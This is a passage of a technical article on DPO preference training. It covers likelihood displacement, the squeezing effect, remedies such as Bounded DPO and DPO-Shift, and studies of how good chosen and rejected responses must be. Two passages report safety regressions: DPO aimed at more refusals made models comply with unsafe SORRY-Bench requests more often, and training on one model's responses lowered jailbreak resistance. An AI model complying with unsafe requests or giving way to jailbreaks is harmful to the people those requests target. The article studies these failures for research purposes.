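The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign, because Llama-3-8B still answered yes with a different token. In the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say yes. Razin and colleagues saw similar results with IPO in place of DPO, and with base models that had skipped SFT, so the effect requires neither the DPO penalty nor the SFT stage.

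### How a third token gains

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, W_z. The dot product W_z · h is the token's logit, and a softmax over all the logits gives the next-token probabilities. When both responses are single tokens, they share the softmax's denominator, which cancels:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = (W_y⁺ − W_y⁻) · h

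If training changes only h, each step moves it in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻. The logit of any token z then changes in proportion to W_z · (W_y⁺ − W_y⁻). Any component that W_y⁺ and W_y⁻ share cancels in the subtraction, and the logit rises most for the tokens whose vectors have the largest dot product with the difference.

In a two-dimensional example, the first number in each vector measures negation and the second is high for plain, common answers. If "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (2.5, −1), subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 2). The negation component nearly cancels, and its sign changes because "Never" expresses stronger negation than "No".

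| Token | Vector | Logit change per unit of movement | Probability before | Probability after 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | +1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never (rejected) | (2.5, −1) | −3.25 | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Training went very well by DPO's measure, since the odds of "No" over "Never" rose from 18 to 1 to about 88,000 to 1. But "Yes" is also a plain answer, and it lacks the negation that slowed the rise of "No", so its logit rose three times as fast. If the pair had been "Yes" over "No", the difference would have pointed towards agreement, and other spellings of "yes" would have gained.

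Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and real training also changes the token vectors. Razin and colleagues' theorem covers both kinds of change. It shows that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster the larger this sum is:

W_y⁺ · W_y⁻ + Σ π(z|x) · W_z · (W_y⁺ − W_y⁻)

The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The sum over all other tokens measures how closely they match the direction of the update, giving more weight to probable tokens.

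### The CHES score

For longer responses, the gradient formula from the previous section gives a simple condition. Applied to the chosen response itself, it shows that a small step on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

∇log π(y⁺) · ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁺) · ∇log π(y⁻)

The chosen response therefore loses probability if its gradient has a larger dot product with the rejected response's gradient than with itself. Computing these gradients for every pair in a dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score from hidden vectors, which they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

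CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term is large when the model represents the two responses similarly. The second term subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself, so that long vectors alone don't produce a high score. A higher score predicts more displacement. If S⁺ is (3, 1) and S⁻ is (2, 2), the score is 8 − 10 = −2.

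CHES simplifies their theorem for multi-token responses, which gives every pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. They set all the coefficients to one because most were positive in the models and datasets they checked. The theorem also assumes that training can change each hidden vector freely.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained on five separate subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. For each model, the higher a subset's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the subsets with the lowest scores, the chosen responses gained probability. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the dot product of their last hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

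But CHES also depends on length. More than 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If the rejected response in the example were twice as long and S⁻ doubled to (4, 4), the score would rise from −2 to 6. The rejected response tended to be the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs, so the test doesn't separate similarity from relative length. Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised version, which replaces the sums of hidden vectors with averages, and they used it in their experiment on refusals.

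### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models from 2024, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and used a judge model to identify refusals. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the chosen response. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

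Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. As in the example of preferring "No" over "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over a similar one made both less likely and shifted probability to answers that complied. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preference for certain refusals was not the cause.

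Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, which fits this explanation less neatly. Training on these pairs could not have taken probability from a chosen refusal, and if it had only taken probability from the two non-refusals, refusals might have gained some of it. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to describe in general which responses gain probability.

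They then compared three remedies:

- **Filtering.** Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rate fell again.
- **An imitation term.** Adding an SFT loss on the chosen response prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
- **Better pairs.** Human-labeled responses from a varied set of models caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals.

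Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest CHES scores. A developer could find many of the same pairs by reading the judge's labels, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training pairs should contain clearly different responses than that CHES is needed to find them. The score would be more useful for general chat, where no label identifies the important difference, but the paper does not test whether filtering improves models there.

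### Pushing down what is already improbable

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to the probability of the rejected response rather than its similarity to the chosen one. If training could adjust each logit directly, a step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token would lower that token's logit and raise every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. Among the other tokens, the most probable one's logit would rise most.

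With four possible tokens, and a step of size 1 that pushes down the least probable or the most probable one, the probabilities change like this:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.749 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.126 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.09, almost all of it from B and C, which the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all three other tokens. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response is already improbable and the model is very confident of something else, which is common when other models or people wrote the responses.

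They tested this on Pythia models from 2023 and Qwen1.5 models from 2024, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses all lost probability, as did rephrasings of both. The rephrasings of the chosen response, which were equally good answers, lost probability faster than the chosen response itself. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position along the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The model had come to put much more probability on the tokens it ranked first, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. Many developers use only a single pass, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

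Squeezing cannot explain the single-token experiments, however. Where the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the chosen token's push lowers the other logits by as much as the rejected token's push raises them, so only the logits of the two tokens change. If training could change each logit independently, a preference for "Yes" over "No" could only have raised the probability of "Yes", but in Llama-3-8B it fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Explaining that drop requires the shared vectors in Razin and colleagues' account. Squeezing can start only after the first token where the two responses differ, and it affects other responses through shared parameters.

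Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. This made the model slightly worse at first, and ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of an ordinary SFT model only 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO on both models, ChatGPT preferred the answers of the model trained on both responses 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. However, the method gives the model extra training on answers that the developer doesn't want, which would be hard to justify if the rejected responses were dangerous.

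### Adding an imitation term

The most direct repair is to add the SFT loss that CPO and ORPO already include:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y⁺|x)

The coefficient on the chosen response's gradient becomes β · σ(−margin) + α. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the imitation term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO, and its share grows as the margin widens.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model, on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Under plain DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. With the imitation term at α = 1, the chosen responses' probability rose towards 100% and the policy moved far from the reference model. A hundred passes over so few examples would encourage memorisation under many losses, so this setup exaggerates the danger. Still, adding the term weakens DPO's restraint on moving away from the reference model, and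 if α is too low, the chosen responses still lose probability.

### DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less probable than under the reference model. With s for the implicit reward, the loss is

loss = −log σ( s⁺ − s⁻ − λ · max(0, −s⁺) )

As long as s⁺ is positive, DPO-Positive is the same as ordinary DPO. Once s⁺ turns negative, each further unit it falls reduces the margin by 1 + λ units. A large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can still offset this, so the penalty discourages displacement without ruling it out. The penalty also does nothing more to raise the chosen response once it is back at its reference level. In Cho and colleagues' toy example with four prompts, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but barely raised it, and some responses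 outside the pairs gained probability instead.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected response instead:

loss = −log σ( s⁺ − f · s⁻ )

Here f is a number slightly below 1 that scales the downward push on the rejected response. An UltraFeedback pair in which the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." shows the effect most clearly. Under DPO, the model learns nothing from this pair because the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel. With f = 0.9, a tenth of the upward push remains, and the pair becomes a weak SFT example. With f = 1.05, the net push is downward, and Llama 3 8B soon wrote unreadable text when trained with this value.

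For one small step, DPO-Shift provably raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to DPO whenever the gradients of the two responses have a positive dot product. The dot product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. However, DPO-Shift also reduces the margin between the two responses in most pairs, so the policy ranks responses less accurately. It also loses DPO's exact link to RLHF, because the term β log Z(x) no longer cancels when the two rewards have different weights.

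On MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. Lowering f made the chosen responses more probable, so the setting that most strongly prevented displacement gave worse answers than DPO. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed f beat DPO's 6.88, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings for each model, so the best scores may be partly due to luck. They also report that DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO, but their judge saw the reference answer and considered how close each response was to it, which favors a method that keeps answers like the reference probable.

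### Bounded DPO

Cho and colleagues' own repair, Bounded DPO, limits how much the rejected response can contribute to the margin. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

π_mix(y⁻|x) = λ · π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y⁻|x)

loss = −log σ( β · [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · [log π_mix(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The rejected response's probability under π_mix cannot fall below (1 − λ) times its reference probability, however improbable it becomes under the model being trained. With λ = 0.5, lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most β · log 2 to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the chosen response.

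This also sets a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. The margin is zero when training starts, so if the loss on a pair never rises, the margin never becomes negative. The chosen response's probability then stays at or above 1 − λ times its reference value, which is half when λ = 0.5. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the bound is not guaranteed for every pair.

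Bounded DPO removes most of the pressure to lower a rejected response's probability once that response is rare. For a single pair, its loss is lowest when the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1, as in SFT, whereas DPO's loss can reach its minimum when that probability is below 1.

The table compares the pushes in the running example and in the variant where both responses have lost probability. It uses β = 0.1, α = 1, f = 0.9, λ = 5 for DPO-Positive (picked for illustration) and λ = 0.5 for Bounded DPO. It leaves out a common factor of β.

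| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Loss | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −3 | DPO | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| | DPO with imitation term | 10.378 | 0.378 |
| | DPO-Positive | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| | DPO-Shift | 0.385 | 0.346 |
| | Bounded DPO | 0.434 | 0.021 |
| −5, −10 | DPO | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| | DPO with imitation term | 10.378 | 0.378 |
| | DPO-Positive | 5.285 | 0.881 |
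| | DPO-Shift | 0.401 | 0.361 |
| | Bounded DPO | 0.606 | Almost 0 |

Cho and colleagues compared four of these losses on Qwen2.5 models. They trained the models on UltraFeedback for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on UltraInteract for GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with imitation term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
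| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO came first in every column, but by small amounts and with one training run per setting. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of nearly two points, about the size of the largest gap in either IFEval column. These results don't show that fixing displacement makes much difference to general instruction following.

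### Changing the distance from the reference model

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, its contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the flawed objective's optimum gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. Both objectives lead to the same DPO loss, so the loss doesn't exclude this outcome, although that doesn't prove that training will reach it.

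SquaredPO therefore replaces t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. This changes a response's score from β log t to β(log t)/t. In the reported experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on Reddit summaries showed less displacement with SquaredPO than with DPO, and its answers were competitive. But the new score peaks at t = e, so once the chosen response is more than about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model, the loss pushes its probability back down. This limit is tight for a whole response, whose probability can easily change a thousandfold.

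### When displacement does harm

DPO has improved many chat models even though displacement is common, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. An open-ended question has many good answers, and probability lost by one can go to another. In a test from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of semantically similar ones, while the probability of an independently written response barely changed. Displacement is more likely to cause harm when few responses are acceptable and the main alternative is bad. Refusing an unsafe request is such a case, and a mathematics problem may be another, which would fit NCA's advantage over DPO on reasoning tasks.

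A developer can take both explanations of displacement into account by choosing rejected responses that differ clearly from the chosen one but that the model is still fairly likely to write, such as a confident wrong answer. Razin and colleagues recommend clearly different responses, and their theory suggests caution with pairs edited to differ in only one detail. But a very different rejected response may be one the model would never write, which is where squeezing is worst. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to these "easy negatives". The loss on such a pair is already small, but the gradient from the rejected response can remain large and noisy.

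That describes the pair only at the start of training, because DPO itself makes the rejected response less probable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore proposes weakening the downward push on the rejected response only once it has become very improbable. It argues that the push is useful until then, but afterwards adds little preference learning while still shifting probability. It also warns against judging a run by its margin, which can be large because the rejected response has become much less probable, even if the chosen response and unrelated answers have lost probability too.

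Filtering out similar pairs also has a drawback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that these pairs may still carry useful information, even if a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues had to discard at least 85% of the pairs to prevent the fall. The experiments whose scores or probabilities are reported here used models from 2023 or 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not clear how often displacement does harm in larger or newer models.

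## How good the chosen and rejected responses need to be

Good responses come from people or large models and cost far more than bad ones, which are almost free. Developers building preference pairs therefore want to know how good the chosen responses must be and how bad the rejected ones should be. Two studies from 2025 give different advice. Both used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through SFT but not preference training. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues conclude that once the chosen response is about as good as what the model already writes, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters most.

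These claims are hard to test separately because an experiment that fixes the chosen quality, the rejected quality or the gap can only vary the other two together. For example, improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one the same also widens the gap.

### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and collected five responses to each from existing datasets and Mistral models. They ranked the responses with a reward model and called the tiers best, high, medium, low and worst. In one set of runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In the other, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

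The table gives the gap in average reward between the two tiers, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the average score on four other benchmarks. The four are GSM8K, IFEval, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The benchmark scores are averages over three training runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four |
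|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the quality of the rejected one. Changing the rejected response moved the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%, while changing the chosen response moved it from 25.8% to 36.5%. The second comparison overstates the effect of chosen quality, because the gap between the chosen and rejected responses also doubled. But best-over-low and low-over-worst pairs have similar gaps, and training on them gave win rates of 34.5% and 25.8%. Training on best-over-high pairs also gave a higher win rate than training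 on high-over-worst pairs, even though the gap was less than half as large.

The other four benchmarks don't show the same asymmetry. Improving the chosen response from low to best added about 3 points on average, and worsening the rejected response from high to worst added about 2. High-over-worst pairs did better than all pairs with the best response chosen, except best-over-worst. The evidence that the chosen response's quality matters more therefore comes largely from AlpacaEval 2.

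AlpacaEval 2 results were similar on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. The win rate ranged from 19.2% to 20.9% as the rejected response varied, and rose from 15.2% to 20.9% as the chosen response improved. IFEval scores were below the untrained model's 74.3% in every run on this dataset, and lowest, at 66.5%, when the chosen responses came from the low tier.

Pan and colleagues also compared datasets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate by 0.8 points. When they kept the gap roughly constant and improved both responses, the win rate rose by 7.1 and 8.7 points. They report a larger gain of 3.0 to 4.6 points from widening the gap while holding the quality of the chosen responses constant, but in that comparison the datasets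 with the wider gap also had better chosen responses.

SFT on the best responses alone gave a win rate of 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as the 36.5% from DPO on best-over-worst pairs. So on this dataset, a model could get nearly all of the gain by imitating good responses.

### Preferring weak responses to weaker ones

Geng and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the chosen responses are not worth imitating. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one, even if SFT on the weak response would make the model worse. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" means the quality gap between the two responses.

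In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public leaderboard. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

In a second experiment, each prompt included a request for bold section headings, and a response counted as better if it had more of them. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average before training.

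| Training | Headings in each answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings moved the model towards writing three. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two taught the model that more headings are better, and it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. This is far more than any reader wants, and it shows that a model can go well beyond the chosen response in the direction the pair indicates, since the pair doesn't indicate where to stop. SFT can overshoot too. Training on responses with nine headings led the model to write an average of 24.6.

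### Matching an expensive dataset

The main test was on a realistic training run. The original preference data for Tülu 3 came from many strong models, and GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model in the same family. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's response was better.

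| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, because the 63.4 comes from the best of five runs with different random seeds. The developers of Tülu 3 also picked their best run. But the similarity of the two results is surprising, since GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and Qwen 2.5 3B's only 3.98. Another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, also had similar results with both datasets. It scored 50.0 before preference training, 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its own original data.

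Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. When GPT-4o relabeled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9.

However, the chosen responses were weak only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B and Tülu-3-8B-SFT have almost the same average score, but Qwen scores 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Tülu only 31.2%. Tülu's MATH score may have risen to 42.6% because it learned from solutions better than its own. The Llama pairs are cleaner evidence, because Llama 3.2 3B solves slightly fewer GSM8K problems than Tülu (75.7% compared with 76.0%), yet training on its responses raised Tülu's score to 81.5%. Even chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is 11 points weaker than Tülu on average, improved Tülu by 2 points.

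A larger model can also be worse than a smaller one in some respects, and the pairs then teach its weaknesses. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (to get past its refusals with specially written prompts) than the 1.5B model. Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it learnt to prefer the 3B model's responses. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

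### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average scores.

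Benchmark results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. The main exception was the dataset with chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which helped less than its gap would suggest, probably because those responses were much worse than Tülu's own.

They also took the best result for each model that supplied the chosen responses. Once that model was as good as Tülu, using a stronger one improved DPO's results only slightly. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model still beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. This comparison may be unfair to SFT, because Tülu had already been trained with SFT on responses from strong models and people.

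Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse than it was before preference training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or 14B model. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement was unusually harmful because even the rejected responses were much better than what Tülu could write, so training discouraged good behavior.

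Wrong labels may have contributed. If two models are almost equally good on average, the smaller one will often write the better response, and labeling by size gets those pairs wrong. The 80.5% agreement with GPT-4o is for the 3B and 1.5B models, and agreement could be much lower for the 72B and 32B models. But wrong labels alone would more naturally explain a small gain than a loss.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

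Geng and colleagues explain delta learning with a simple mathematical model. Each input x is a random point in a high-dimensional space, and its correct label is yes or no depending on which side of a plane it lies on. A classifier is a vector θ that answers yes when θ · x is positive. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the correct vector θ*. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70%, and 72 degrees gives 60%.

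The student has 80% accuracy, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy label each input. The stronger teacher's label is the chosen one and the weaker teacher's is the rejected one. If the teachers agree, the upward and downward pushes cancel and the student doesn't change. If they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

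θ_strong − θ_weak

where both vectors have length one. The part of this difference that points towards the correct vector is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. It is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is more accurate, no matter how good the student already is.

The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which do the most harm if they point in the same direction as the student's own errors. This is unlikely, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

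The improvement can be very small, though. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student can reach at most 80.2% accuracy. Training also has to stop at the right time. The update direction never changes, so a student that trained forever would end up pointing along θ_strong − θ_weak, with about 57% accuracy.

The student can gain more if the teachers share many of their errors, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction. This may help explain why pairs from one model family work well. A consistent difference between the teachers that has nothing to do with accuracy doesn't cancel, and the theorem covers it only if it is unrelated to the student's errors. The expected gain in the theoretical model also keeps growing with the gap and never plateaus. The model supports the claim that delta learning is possible better than it explains how large the gains are in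 language models.

### Comparing the two studies

The two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Pan and colleagues doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate with low-over-worst pairs, which fits the idea that mediocre responses can be useful when paired with worse ones. Geng and colleagues found that very weak chosen responses limit the gain, so they agree that the quality of the chosen response matters up to a point.

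Their measures of the gap can't be converted into each other, because one is the difference between two reward model scores and the other is a difference on GPT-4o's five-point scale. If most of the gaps that Pan and colleagues tested were already past the plateau, widening them further would have made little difference, which is what they found on AlpacaEval 2.

A small gap also means different things in the two studies. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt with a reward model, so the chosen response in each pair was the better one according to that model. Geng and colleagues always chose the larger model's response, so when the average gap was small, many labels were probably wrong. This could explain why best-over-high pairs worked well in the first study while 72B-over-32B pairs did harm in the second.

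The training differed too. Pan and colleagues used the standard DPO loss with β = 0.1 and two passes through the data. Geng and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the response's length, used β values of 5 or 10, and made a single pass.

Even so, the AlpacaEval 2 results are hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' argument that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on performance. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original Tülu 3 data higher than those from Qwen 2.5 3B, but training on the Tülu 3 data gave a win rate of 32.8%, compared with 36.1% for the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B's own win rate is only 17.8%, far below that of the student trained on its responses.

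Part of the conflict may come from the judges. For 10,000 prompts in one version of UltraFeedback, the reward model that Pan and colleagues used ranked the responses differently from a language model acting as judge. One judge may therefore put responses in the top tier that another rates as ordinary. A direct test would score the same responses with both judges and vary the quality of the chosen and rejected responses over the same range.

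### Reasoning models

Both studies mostly tested models that answer directly. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied delta learning to Nemotron-8B, which writes out long reasoning before its answer. The training data were solutions to mathematics problems, with those from a 7-billion-parameter model chosen over those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The results were similar to those of DPO on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with correct solutions chosen over incorrect ones. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

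Lee and colleagues then kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected responses and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science and coding problems rose steadily. A judge model scored the coherence of the reasoning steps on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to 2.08. They conclude that models learn broader reasoning skills from a wider gap, while Pan and colleagues, who used the same design, credit the quality of the chosen responses. This design alone can't establish either explanation, because the rejected responses stayed the same and the chosen responses therefore improved by exactly as much as the gap widened.

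Lee and colleagues also tested whether the gap is mainly about reaching the right answer. They built pairs from a single model's solutions, those of Nemotron-4B, using every combination of correct and incorrect responses. Before training on these pairs, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Correct-over-incorrect pairs raised this to 73.0%, and incorrect-over-incorrect pairs to 71.9%. Pairs with an incorrect solution chosen over a correct one also raised the average, to somewhere between those two scores.

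They take this as evidence that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. The reversed pairs make that doubtful, because correct solutions presumably contain better reasoning on average, so preferring incorrect ones should have made the model worse. Some of the gain may instead come from something all the pairs share, such as the kind of text they contain. In the earlier delta learning work, by contrast, reversing the preference between an 8B model's responses and a 3B model's lowered the score below that of the untrained model, as a quality-based explanation would predict.

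The largest use of delta learning among these studies is in *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* built preference pairs for its reasoning models by choosing responses from Qwen3 32B over responses from Qwen3 0.6B, both in thinking mode. When the starting model had already gone through SFT on reasoning examples, more SFT on the 32B model's responses lowered the score on every evaluation task, while DPO on the pairs gave strong gains in mathematics and coding.

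The developers suspect that SFT failed because Qwen3 32B's responses were weaker than the examples Olmo 3 had already learnt from. If so, this is a case of delta learning, even though the chosen responses came from a capable model. Pan and colleagues got a different result on UltraFeedback, where SFT on the best responses was nearly as good as DPO. This is probably because those responses were still much better than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT wrote, while Olmo 3 had little left to gain from imitating Qwen3 32B.

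The benefit also lasted into the next stage of training, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had first gone through DPO did better overall than one that had only gone through SFT.

### When labeling by model size fails

Some later results are much less favorable to pairs from two models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained six models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on two versions of a preference dataset. In the original version, a language model had judged responses from many models. For the second version, they regenerated all the chosen responses with Qwen3 4B and all the rejected ones with Qwen3 0.6B. The original data improved all six models on average. The regenerated data made half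 of them worse, and the rest either stayed about the same or improved much less than with the original data.

Curci and colleagues repeated the comparison with OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original dataset was designed for. The original data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average, even though these pairs included Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, which has the same model sizes as the Olmo 3 recipe. Weak chosen responses can't explain this result. They argue that each model has its own writing habits, and that training picks up on these habits rather than on quality.

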